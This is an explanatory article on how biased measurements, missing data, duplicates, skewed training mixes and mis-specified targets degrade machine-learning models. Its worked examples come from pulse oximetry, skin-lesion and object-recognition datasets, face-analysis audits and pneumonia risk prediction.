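Suppose a patient's true oxygen saturation is 92% and the readings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94% if they average 92%, and about 40% will be if they average 93.5%. The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy, the root mean square error, rises only from 2.0 to 2.5 points, and both figures are within the 3-point limit that US regulators use. Martin and colleagues also found in their data that this measure is insensitive to bias.

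Studies disagree about whether oximeters read too high overall. The American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025) summarises EquiOx, a study of 631 intensive-care patients in San Francisco. Readings were typically 1.7 points too low, and the adjusted difference between dark and light skin was only 0.5 points. However, a fifth of the readings were too high, which is more dangerous than reading too low, and these errors were more common in patients with dark skin. Martin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the disagreement, as all five of their devices read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones, so the average error depends on how ill the patients are.

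The size of the error also depends on the device. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pooled more than 10,000 data points for one device from nine studies. It found a clear difference between dark and light skin only at saturations of 70–80%, where the difference was 0.28 points.

### What a model learns from the readings

If a model trains on oximeter readings and later receives readings from the same kind of device, it can learn to allow for the average error. But that average mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose that, among patients with a reading of 94%, true oxygen saturation averages 94% in the four-fifths with light skin and 92.5% in the fifth with dark skin. A model that can't tell the groups apart will treat all these patients as if they had 93.7%, which is 0.3 points too low on average for those with light skin and 1.2 points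 too high for those with dark skin.

Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, trained pairs of models that were identical except that one received the oximeter reading and the other the saturation from a blood sample. Among the patients with the most misleading oximeter readings, those at least 3 points too high, the models predicted 63% of deaths with the blood values and 59% with the oximeter. The difference is modest, probably because the models had many other inputs.

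Some models may be able to infer which patients' readings are less reliable. In *Bias in vital signs?*, researchers trained models to predict patients' ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.72 with oximeter readings and 0.60 with readings from an arterial line. A model that can infer ethnicity this way could reproduce biased labels more closely, as in the experiments by Ceccon and colleagues, but with accurate labels it could use the same information to correct for the device's errors.

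Accurate labels are hard to guarantee because oximeter readings also influence treatment and diagnosis. Harvard Medical School describes a study of more than 3,000 patients in which Black, Hispanic and Asian patients had higher readings than white patients at the same true saturation, and also received less supplemental oxygen. Doctors also use oximeters to grade sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that oxygen-based scoring picked up roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events seen in airflow for Black participants than for white ones. A model trained to predict that score from overnight oximeter readings would have the same fault in its inputs and labels, so its test results would not reveal it.

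### What a blank entry means

A missing diagnosis may mean that a patient is healthy or that nobody checked. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with diabetes, but 900 people see a doctor in the first group and only 600 in the second. If the doctors diagnose every case they see and having diabetes doesn't affect who goes, the records will show 180 cases in the first group and 120 in the second. If a model treats blanks as "healthy", the second group will appear healthier even though both groups have the same rate of diabetes. Among people with a blank entry, 9.1% in the second group have diabetes, compared with 2.4% in the first.

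Developers can model the missingness by adding an input for whether the patient saw a doctor. From a sample with reliable diagnoses, the model can then learn that a blank means no diabetes for people who went and a 20% risk for people who did not, whichever group they belong to. Developers can also use imputation, which fills each gap with an estimate based on similar patients. Estimates based on the people who saw a doctor would give the same 20%. But if the people who stayed away are sicker than the rest, 20% is too low, and finding this out requires testing a sample of the people who stayed away, because the existing records can't show it.

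Gaps can also carry useful information. Doctors tend to order an arterial blood test when they are worried, so knowing that a patient was tested can help predict that they will get worse. If the hospital later starts testing everyone, that signal disappears, and the data the model was trained on no longer matches the data it is used on. The problem is probably smaller for routine measurements. In *Bias in vital signs?*, predicting ethnicity from how often staff took vital signs gave a score of only 0.57.

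### The same patient on both sides of the test

Duplicates do the most harm when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Suppose a model is right for 80% of new patients and for every patient it has memorised. If a fifth of the test set consists of patients from the training set, the model will score 84%. A model that memorises nothing and is right for 82% of patients will score lower, even though it is better on new patients. Duplicates can therefore make a model look better than it is and lead a developer to choose the worse one.

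Comparing files finds exact copies but misses separate photographs of the same skin lesion. The safest approach is to assign each patient, with all their records, to either training or testing. This matters for measurements too. Martin and colleagues took 5,656 blood samples from 903 patients, so splitting the samples at random would put most patients in both training and testing.

Removing overlap between the training and test sets requires reliable identifiers, which the HAM10000 skin images did not always have. It makes the test score more accurate but does not improve the model. Duplicates within the training set are usually less serious, since they only give some patients extra weight.

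### Recalibrating old readings

Recalibration converts each reading into an estimate of the true value, using a formula fitted to pairs of readings and reference measurements. Gruber and colleagues note that such corrections matter for prediction mainly when the instrument changes, and that the formula adds its own uncertainty. In the third row of the table, for example, developers who knew the old sensor's average error and variance could adjust the model for the new sensor and eliminate the added error.

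If the instrument stays the same after training, subtracting a constant from every reading achieves nothing, because the model has already adjusted for the offset during training. Recalibration then helps only if the formula uses information that the model lacks, such as skin tone. According to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*, hospitals do not systematically measure or record skin pigmentation, so clinicians rely on self-reported race instead.

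*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) rejects using race to correct oximeter readings. In its data, oximeters read 2.60 points too high on average for Black patients and 2.47 for Asian patients, against 1.71 for all patients. The racial gap also widened at lower readings, so a single correction per group would be wrong for many patients. Errors can also vary within a group. If a device is accurate for half the group and reads 3 points too high for the other half, subtracting the average of 1.5 leaves everyone's reading wrong by 1.5 points. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* describes formulas that use skin tone directly, but evaluates them in computer simulations.

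### Measuring some patients twice

Researchers can get the numbers needed for recalibration by measuring part of the sample twice. If two readings of the same patient have independent errors with a variance of 3 each, the difference between the readings has a variance of 6. They can therefore halve this variance to find the error variance, and then calculate the attenuation factor of 0.75, without knowing anyone's true oxygen level.

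Repeating a measurement with the same kind of device does not reveal errors that the readings share. Two oximeters that both read 1.5 points too high on dark skin will give matching readings. Detecting the error requires an arterial blood sample, and most patients who have one taken are very ill. Martin and colleagues warn that poor circulation in such patients may affect the readings, so their results may not fully apply to people at home.

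Second readings can also make the input more accurate. Averaging two readings for every patient, both in training and when the model is used, would cut the added error in the example from 2.25 to about 1.29. Averaging only in training would recreate the blood pressure mismatch.

### Better oximeters and the rules for testing them

Of these remedies, only a better instrument also helps patients whose care involves no model. Building one requires manufacturers to test their devices on different skin tones, which the rules for a long time did not require. The international standard that applied until 2026 required data from only ten people and did not mention skin tone.

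In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter tests for pulse oximeters. Its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) recommends at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and at least 3,000 pairs of readings. The overall error should be below 3 points. The average error should differ between skin-tone groups by less than 1.5 points at saturations above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points at 70–85%.

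The number of volunteers matters because twenty readings from one finger repeat whatever is unusual about that person. Suppose a device's average error varies between people with a standard deviation of 2 points. With five people in each of two skin-tone groups, the measured difference between the groups has a standard error of about 1.3 points, nearly as large as the proposed limit. With 50 in each, it falls to 0.4 points. *We have been auditing the wrong layer*, a newsletter article, describes a comparison of 34 oximeters in which 18 could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included.

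Martin and colleagues think the limits may still be too loose. A difference of 1.5 points is at the upper end of what they found in their five devices, and those differences were enough to cause many more missed cases in patients with dark skin.

The new international standard, published in April 2026, requires manufacturers to determine skin-tone bias and to test more people from a wider range of backgrounds, according to iTeh Standards' *April 2026* (2026). The FDA's draft is not binding and was still unfinished in October 2026, when the agency made it a second-tier priority for the next fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026).

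Manufacturers have begun selling or preparing new devices. In June 2026 Medtronic announced FDA clearance for a system designed to be more consistent across skin tones. A Philips sensor followed in July, with an error of 1.6 points across a range of skin tones, according to *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026). That is well below the FDA's limit, but an overall error can hide a difference between groups. The share of low-oxygen cases missed in each group would be more informative.

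Hospitals that buy better oximeters will also change the inputs to models trained on readings from the old ones. Before the switch, they could take paired readings with the old and new devices on a few hundred patients of varied skin tones, run the model on each set, and see whether the model needs recalibrating or retraining.

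## Does a more diverse training set make a model work for more people?

Accurate inputs and labels don't help people whom a dataset leaves out. The German biopsy collection, for example, has hardly any lesions on the darkest skin, so a model trained on it would learn very little about patients with that skin type. The usual remedy is to collect more varied data, which often works. But the benefit depends on whether the model has to treat the missing people differently from everyone else, and sometimes the new data makes a model worse.

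### Representative, balanced and broad samples

A dataset can be diverse in several senses. A representative sample matches the make-up of the population the model will serve. A balanced sample has the same number of examples from every group. A broad sample includes every condition that matters, such as each skin tone, body site and type of camera, in any proportions.

Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have light skin and 10% have dark skin. A representative sample of 1,000 patients has 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin, while a balanced one has 500 of each. The balanced sample would still not be broad if one hospital took all 500 photographs of dark skin with one camera.

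Whether a representative or a balanced sample is better depends on what it is for. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have light skin and 10% have dark skin, and a model is right for 90% of the first group and 70% of the second. On a representative test set it scores 88%, which is its accuracy for the clinic as a whole. On a balanced set it scores 80%, which understates the clinic's overall accuracy, but the balanced set gives a more precise estimate for patients with dark skin. If each set has 1,000 patients and one in ten has a melanoma, the representative set includes only ten melanomas on dark skin, while the balanced set includes 50. If the model misses 30% of these melanomas, the estimated miss rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points with ten cases and 6 points with 50. Developers can estimate both overall accuracy and each group's accuracy from a balanced test set by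 scoring the groups separately and then averaging the scores in proportion to the groups' real sizes.

### Giving scarce examples more weight

If the training set is unrepresentative and collecting more data is impossible, developers can make the scarce examples count for more. Importance weighting multiplies each example's loss by

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the training set.

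Suppose 20% of patients have dark skin but only 20 of 1,000 training photographs show it. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.02, or 10, and each of the other 980 gets about 0.82. The 20 photographs then contribute a fifth of the total weight, as they would in a representative sample. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) notes that the weighted loss equals the population's loss on average, but can vary widely between samples when some weights are large. Here one odd photograph of dark skin counts as much as ten unweighted ones. If losses vary equally within both groups, the weighted average over 1,000 photographs is only about as precise as an ordinary average over 377.

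Weighting also cannot add missing cases. If none of the 20 photographs shows a melanoma on the sole of a foot, counting each photograph ten times still gives the model no example of one. If the whole group is missing, its weight cannot be calculated because the formula divides by zero.

A large network that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss left on any of them, so multiplying an example's loss by ten has little effect.

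Rolf and colleagues tested weighting on five datasets of images, text and tables. They kept each training set the same size and varied its mix from all one group to all the other. On the two image datasets, they also tried group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. There, both methods helped most when one group had very few examples, and the benefit shrank as the mix improved. Weighting had little effect on two of the other three datasets and made predictions worse on the third. The mix of examples affected performance more consistently than the training method did.

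### Dividing a training set between groups

To work out what mix to collect, Rolf and colleagues model a group's error as

error for group g = σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ,

where n_g is the number of training examples from that group and n is the total number from all groups. The constants σ² and τ² set how much error comes from a shortage of each, while p and q set how fast that error falls as data grows. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data there is. All three of σ², τ² and δ can differ between groups.

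Both counts matter, for example, in a model that predicts the length of hospital stays. Suppose each extra year of age lengthens a stay by the same amount in two hospitals, but one hospital keeps every patient a day longer. Patients from both hospitals help to estimate the effect of age, so the error in that estimate depends on n. Only a hospital's own patients help to estimate its usual length of stay, so the error in that estimate depends on n_g.

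If the total is fixed, the split between groups affects only the first term. The average error over the population is lowest when swapping one example between groups no longer changes it. This happens when each group's share of the training set is proportional to

(γσ²)^(1/(p+1)),

where γ is the group's share of the population.

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 photographs for a population that is 10% group A and 90% group B. Let σ² be 20 for both groups and p be 1, so the first term is 20 / n_g. The best ratio of A to B photographs is then √0.1 to √0.9, or 1 to 3. The table shows the error that the first term adds under three splits.

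| Photographs of A and B | Added error, A | Added error, B | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 (representative) | 20.0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 250 and 750 (lowest average) | 8.0% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 500 and 500 (balanced) | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

Adding one photograph of group A to the representative split reduces the average error nine times as much as adding one of group B, even though group A is much smaller. If group A also needed more data for the same accuracy, with a σ² of 80 instead of 20, its best share of the training set would rise from 25% to 40%. A developer who cares most about the worst-served group would choose the balanced split in the table and accept a slightly higher average error.

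Rolf and colleagues proved that if groups differ only in size, the training set that minimizes average error must give every smaller-than-average group at least its population share. Developers therefore cannot justify leaving out minorities by claiming that it lowers average error.

In the real datasets, having enough of each group mattered more than the exact split. One task was to tell whether a picture showed something that moves by air or by land, and the groups were animals and vehicles. Average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images, and changed little in between. Over that middle range, each group's error varied much more than the average did, so changing the split could lower one group's error without raising the average much.

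The constants are hard to estimate in advance. Rolf and colleagues drew a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the model, and used it to choose a larger training set that would help the worse-served genre. On average, this set did better for that genre than a balanced or representative one, without raising the overall error. But when they repeated this with ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost zero to 82%.

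### More examples or better features?

A group can also get worse predictions for reasons that more examples will not fix. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference between two groups' errors into three parts:

gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error that comes from a model's typical prediction differing from the best one, for example because the model can only fit straight lines. Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing with the training sample.

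More examples reduce the variance in a model's error, a more flexible model reduces the bias, and only new features reduce the noise. Suppose a model of hospital stays has an average squared error of 10 for men (noise 6, bias 1, variance 3) and 19 for women (noise 10, bias 1, variance 8). Unlimited data would remove the variance and shrink the gap from 9 to 4. Closing the rest would take a new measurement that helps explain why women's stays vary more.

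Developers can rarely measure noise and bias directly, but they can train a model on larger and larger subsets of their data and plot each group's error. If the gap between the groups' errors is still shrinking when the model trains on all the data, more data will probably help. If both curves have flattened, the remaining gap comes from noise or bias.

Chen and colleagues used the Adult census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. The model missed a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, and increasing the training set from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut this gap by 40%. Extrapolating from their results, they estimated that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Much of the difference was among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed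 54% of the women and 46% of the men. More detailed job categories might therefore reduce the gap more than adding people would.

They also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. The number of patients from each ethnic group would not have predicted how accurate the model was for that group. It was most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, while white patients made up 71%. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates (10.9% and 10.3%), yet the model's errors for them differed considerably. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

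For book reviews, predicted ratings were less accurate when the book was by a woman, and women were the smaller group of authors. The learning curves suggested that collecting more reviews of women's books could remove the gap entirely.

Chen and colleagues assume the labels are correct. If the labels understate one group's outcomes, more data can make predictions less accurate for that group, as happened in experiments by Li and colleagues.

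### When the mix makes no difference

Several research teams have found that adding examples from a group sometimes doesn't improve a model's performance for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) investigated why. They trained models on random parts of four datasets, then trained them further on sets of fixed size in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps. The data included chest X-rays, the HAM10000 skin images, online comments and coloured handwritten digits, which they grouped by sex, age, ethnicity, type of image and other attributes.

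The chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the further training used only older patients or none. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included no images from that source. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the original model performed badly, often gained nothing from a larger share of the further training data.

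A better predictor was how differently the model represented the groups. Before a network makes a prediction, it converts the input into a list of numbers, its representation. Alloula and colleagues compared the representations of two groups among examples with the same label. Their main measure was total variation distance, which is 0 if the two groups' representations have the same distribution and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

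In the digits example, the model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and colour had nothing to do with the answer. It represented red and green digits in nearly the same way, and a model trained only on red digits did well on green ones. The representations of digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as those of red and green digits. The mix of high and low digits in the training set mattered, because training on many 2s and 3s does not teach a model whether 8 is odd.

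For a model whose representation stays fixed while only its last layer is retrained, the researchers proved that changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most

2ε + the change in overall accuracy,

where ε is the largest total variation distance for any label. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, no change in the mix can move either group's accuracy by more than four points. The proof does not cover retraining the whole network, but the correlation between distance and sensitivity to the mix appeared there too.

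They then used two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images, to test whether the distances could guide data collection. The groups whose representations differed most came from different imaging procedures or X-ray views, such as frontal and side-on. Balancing the data by these features raised average group accuracy by two or three points, whereas balancing by sex or race had little effect. A hospital paying for a few thousand more X-rays might therefore gain more from varying the views than from equalising the numbers of men and women.

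This result is limited because the researchers divided every attribute into only two groups. A model that does not respond to the share of "non-white" patients could still respond to the share of a particular ethnic group within that category. The researchers also acknowledge that people could misuse such findings to avoid collecting data on marginalised groups. Measuring the distance requires some data from each group, so a developer with no images of dark skin cannot use it to show that those images are unnecessary.

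The obvious groups to balance in a training set can be the wrong ones, as an example from chest X-rays shows. A diagnostic model was more accurate for one sex, and balancing the training data by sex did not fix this. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recounts later work, which found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, and that the model was using these devices as signs of disease. Once the test data was balanced for the devices, the model was equally accurate for both sexes. Drains are a treatment, so a model that relies on them may fail on patients who have the disease but have not yet been treated. Adding more such patients to the training data, of either sex, might correct this, but adding more women would not.

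### Unbalanced sets that work as well as balanced ones

Balance is only one way to stop a model from relying on a misleading clue. Suppose half the photographs in a training set show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and 80% of each kind have water in the background. Of the four combinations of bird and background, two each make up 40% of the set and two each make up 10%. The background doesn't help to tell the birds apart, so training doesn't favour using it. Now suppose that 80% of the waterbirds but only 20% of the landbirds are on water. The set still has two groups of 40% and two of 10%, but the background is now a good clue, and a model that uses it may fail on a waterbird on land.

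Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, studied how often unbalanced mixes of training data work about as well as a balanced one. In a simplified mathematical model with four groups, they calculated the accuracy for 117,649 mixes. The balanced mix scored 92.1%, and more than 11,000 mixes came within 0.3 points of that or did better. They then trained neural networks on 343 mixes of each of four datasets, covering birds, cars, faces and online comments. Many unbalanced mixes matched the balanced one and some beat it, even though the test sets gave every group equal weight.

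Their theory also gives the change in the mix that should improve accuracy fastest, and this change is not always towards balance. In one badly skewed set of 9,000 bird images, average accuracy across the four groups was 76.6%, and the worst group's accuracy was 37.6%. Repeating images of the scarce groups until all four were equal in size barely changed the average (76.8%) and slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy (36.6%). Repeating them to reach the mix derived from the theory raised these figures to 82.1% and 54.1%. The researchers chose this starting mix because the theory predicted a large advantage over balancing there, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

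Developers may not need equal numbers of examples from each group, which helps when one group's examples are scarce or expensive. However, Pan and colleagues mostly studied two attributes with two values each, and the calculations grow quickly as attributes are added. Real populations vary in age, skin tone, region and many other attributes at once.

### When another data source makes a model worse

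Diversity often comes from combining data that different institutions collected, and the institutions differ in more than their patients. Rolf and colleagues used a collection of skin images with 16,965 training images from several studies, 7,401 of them (44%) from a study called SONIC. They trained one model on all the training images and another without SONIC, then tested both on images from the other studies. Leaving out SONIC raised the model's chance of ranking a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one from 89.0% to 90.5%.

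A likely reason is that every SONIC image showed a harmless lesion. Adding them made malignant lesions a smaller share of the training data. It may also have taught the model to associate the look of SONIC photographs with harmless lesions, which doesn't help it classify photographs from elsewhere. The result also contradicts the scaling model above, in which a larger total never increases anyone's error.

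Other researchers have found the same trade-off. According to Alloula and colleagues, *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen et al., 2024) and a 2025 paper by Hulkund and colleagues showed that a model trained on part of a dataset can work better in a particular setting than one trained on all of it.

Outside data is most useful to those with the least data of their own, and the same source can stop being useful as their own records grow. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate what share of its patients will develop a complication. The true rate is 10%, and the hospital has records for 100 patients, which gives a typical error of 3 percentage points. A second hospital offers records for 900 patients, but its rate is 14%. Pooling the records reduces the random error to about 1 point but moves the estimate towards 13.6%, so the typical error rises to 3.8 points. If the first hospital had records for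 only 25 patients, its typical error would be 6 points, and pooling would reduce it to about 4.

The simplest safeguard is to train the model with and without each source and test both versions on local patients. An overall score on the pooled data could hide worse performance on those patients, because the test set would also include data from the new source.

### Household objects around the world

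Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in people's homes, with each household's income recorded. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) used photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries to test five commercial recognition services and one model trained on public data. They counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five predictions matched the label. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was at least 15 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

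Some objects looked different, such as a bar of soap in Nepal that the systems mistook for food. Others appeared in unfamiliar places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. The large public image collections came mostly from North America and Europe, partly because their makers had searched the web in English. Searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns quite different pictures from the same search in English. The labels also caused some trouble, since Dollar Street names some objects by their use. A "refrigerator" in a poor household could be a pot for keeping things cool, and more photographs of refrigerators would not help a model recognise it.

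Much larger datasets alone did not solve the problem. CLIP, which matches images to text, learned from 400 million image–text pairs. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP's top-five accuracy on Dollar Street was 25.7% lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. Other models, including one trained on a billion images, showed similar drops.

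To find out why, they had annotators describe how each photograph differed from three typical pictures of the same object. Unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were the features most associated with mistakes on photographs from low-income homes. Annotators marked texture as distinctive in 10.2% of the low-income photographs and 2.0% of the high-income ones. A model trained to rely less on texture was 0.8% more accurate overall, and 4.1% more accurate on the low-income photographs with unusual textures. Changing how a model is trained can therefore make up for some of what the data lacks, though in this case only a small part.

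In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) changed the data instead. They paid more than 4,500 people in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, fences and dustbins, and collected 61,940 pictures. They trained the last layer of an image classifier on 38,353 ImageNet pictures and compared it with one trained on the same number of pictures, 29,820 of them from GeoDE. Because both training sets were the same size, any difference in accuracy came from which pictures they contained. The table shows accuracy on GeoDE photographs that were not used to train either classifier.

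| Region | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 69.9% | 90.0% |
| Americas | 68.6% | 89.1% |
| West Asia | 69.4% | 88.2% |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3% | 86.5% |
| East Asia | 63.3% | 86.4% |
| Africa | 62.7% | 86.7% |

Accuracy improved in every region, most of all in Africa, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 percentage points to 3.3. But the ratio of Africa's error rate to Europe's rose from 1.24 to 1.33, because Europe's errors fell by a larger proportion.

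Europe's gain of 20 points also suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with geography. The new training pictures and the test pictures came from the same project, which gave all photographers the same instructions, and they look different from pictures people choose to post on the web. To separate the effect of this similarity from that of geography, Ramaswamy and colleagues added GeoDE pictures from one region at a time. Accuracy rose in Europe whichever region they added, but it rose more in the region the pictures came from.

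They also tested the two classifiers on Dollar Street, which other people had collected. Average accuracy on objects found in both datasets rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 63% for light fixtures and from 49% to 61% for cooking pots, but fell from 76% to 68% for dustbins. This is better evidence that the variety itself helped, although the averages do not show whether the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes narrowed.

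GeoDE pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time. Copying images from the web costs far less per picture, but $67,000 is a modest sum for a company that sells a recognition service.

Models trained on street scenes have similar gaps, partly for a different reason. In *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) tested models trained on streets in Germany and neighbouring countries on 10,547 images from six continents. The models outlined people and cars about equally well everywhere, but their performance on buses, trucks, motorcycles, bicycles and riders varied by place. They often located an African minibus correctly and then labelled it a car. When the researchers merged cars, buses and trucks into one category, and did the same for other easily confused classes, much of the variation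 between continents disappeared. Depending on the model and the class, misclassification accounted for 10% to 90% of the variation in how well the models outlined objects.

Merging categories may be enough for a system that only has to avoid collisions. A system that has to predict whether passengers are about to step off a bus would still need pictures of minibuses, with labels that make clear which vehicles count as buses.

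### Face analysis after public audits

In the Gender Shades audit of 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was as high as 34.7% for women with darker skin, and never above 0.8% for men with lighter skin. This difference was not visible in the overall accuracy figures. Rolf and colleagues recount that companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their software served badly, and the software often became more accurate overall as well.

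Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit in 2019. The three companies' error rates for women with darker skin had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. More varied data is a plausible reason the gap shrank considerably at the companies that had come under pressure, but this was not a controlled comparison, and those companies could have changed their algorithms too. Both audits also used the same set of photographs, so the results may overstate how much the software improved for people who aren't in them.

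Collecting more faces can burden the people it is meant to help. Rolf and colleagues warn that gathering data from a particular group can increase surveillance of its members or bypass their consent. GeoDE's makers avoided much of this problem by paying for pictures of objects and keeping identifiable people out of them, but a dataset of faces cannot exclude identifiable people.

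## Why can a model match correct labels and still miss the target?

A model can predict something other than what its users want to know, even with accurate inputs, correct labels and a representative sample. Labels record what happened to people under the treatment they received, but doctors, judges and lenders often want to know what would happen if they made a different decision.

### How asthma came to look protective

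*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate models, neural networks, had an 86% chance on one set of records of rating a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random survivor, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another program, which produced readable rules, found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than pneumonia patients in general.

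This was surprising because doctors consider asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. But the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

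The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but they could see the mistake and correct it. They worried that the networks might have learned other patterns like this one that nobody could see. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.9% had died, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that patients with these conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they had not confirmed it.

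### From matching labels to making decisions

Tal uses the pneumonia case to argue against the label-matching conception of accuracy, on which reproducing good labels is all that accuracy requires. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers score a model by how well its predictions agree with the labels in a test set.
2. Even perfect labels record actual events, such as who died.
3. Those events depend on the care people received as well as on their health, and different people receive different care.
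4. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to separate the two, by asking how different patients would fare under the same stated care.
5. A model can therefore agree with every label and still give the doctor wrong answers.

The pneumonia case is an example of target specification bias, because the intended label was death under the hospitals' usual care, while the target was death under equal care. The deaths were counted correctly, so there was no data acquisition error or label bias. Doctors were right to treat asthmatics more intensively, but doing so made the records misleading. In other cases, target specification bias results from injustice. Tal gives the example of skin cancer in the United States, where Black patients are typically diagnosed at a later stage. A model that accurately predicts diagnoses will reproduce those delays.

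Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of asthmatics and 10% of other patients would die without intensive care, and that intensive care cuts the asthmatics' rate to 5%. The hospitals send every asthmatic, and nobody else, to intensive care. A model that fits the records perfectly will predict a risk of 5% for asthmatics and 10% for the others, although asthmatics are twice as likely to die without intensive care.

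Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, let X be the patient's recorded features, and let Y₀ be the outcome the same patient would have had without intensive care. The model learns E[Y | X], the expected observed outcome. The doctor wants E[Y₀ | X], the expected outcome under a fixed treatment. The difference between them depends on who gets the treatment and how much it helps:

E[Y | X] = E[Y₀ | X] − (share given intensive care) × (average reduction in their risk).

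For the asthmatics, the recorded rate is 20% − 1 × 15%, or 5%. If the hospitals had sent only two-thirds of them to intensive care, with the same average benefit, the recorded rate would have been 10%, and asthma would have appeared to make no difference. The recorded rate equals the risk without treatment only if nobody with those features gets the treatment, or if the treatment makes no difference on average to those who get it.

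### Why better data leaves the 5% in place

The remedies in earlier sections change the labels or the mix of patients, but not how the hospitals treated asthmatics. The table shows what a model would learn in the same example. In the first row, the records list 5% of deaths as survivals and 5% of survivals as deaths.

| Data used for training | Asthmatics | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Records with 5% of labels wrong each way | 9.5% | 14% |
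| The same records, fully corrected | 5% | 10% |
| Ten times as many patients from the same hospitals | 5% | 10% |
| Equal numbers of asthmatics and others | 5% | 10% |
| Target: risk without intensive care | 20% | 10% |

Correcting the labels fixes the estimate for the other patients but moves the estimate for asthmatics further from the target. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Tal writes that this kind of bias tends to grow as data quality improves, because it comes from real effects and not from errors.

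Testing would not reveal the problem either, because the test patients come from the same hospitals. Against the correct records, predicting 5% for every asthmatic gives an average squared error of 0.0475, while predicting 20% gives 0.07. Ordinary scoring therefore ranks the 5% prediction higher, even though using it would get asthmatics sent home.

General-purpose fairness rules don't solve this. A rule that forces the average prediction to be the same for both groups would hide the fact that asthmatics face twice the risk on an ordinary ward. As Tal points out, raising the asthmatics' predicted risk makes the model more accurate about the target and directs care to the people who need it, even though it lowers the model's score against the labels. Fairness and accuracy about the target improve together here, although researchers often describe the two as competing goals.

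### Four risks from one waiting list

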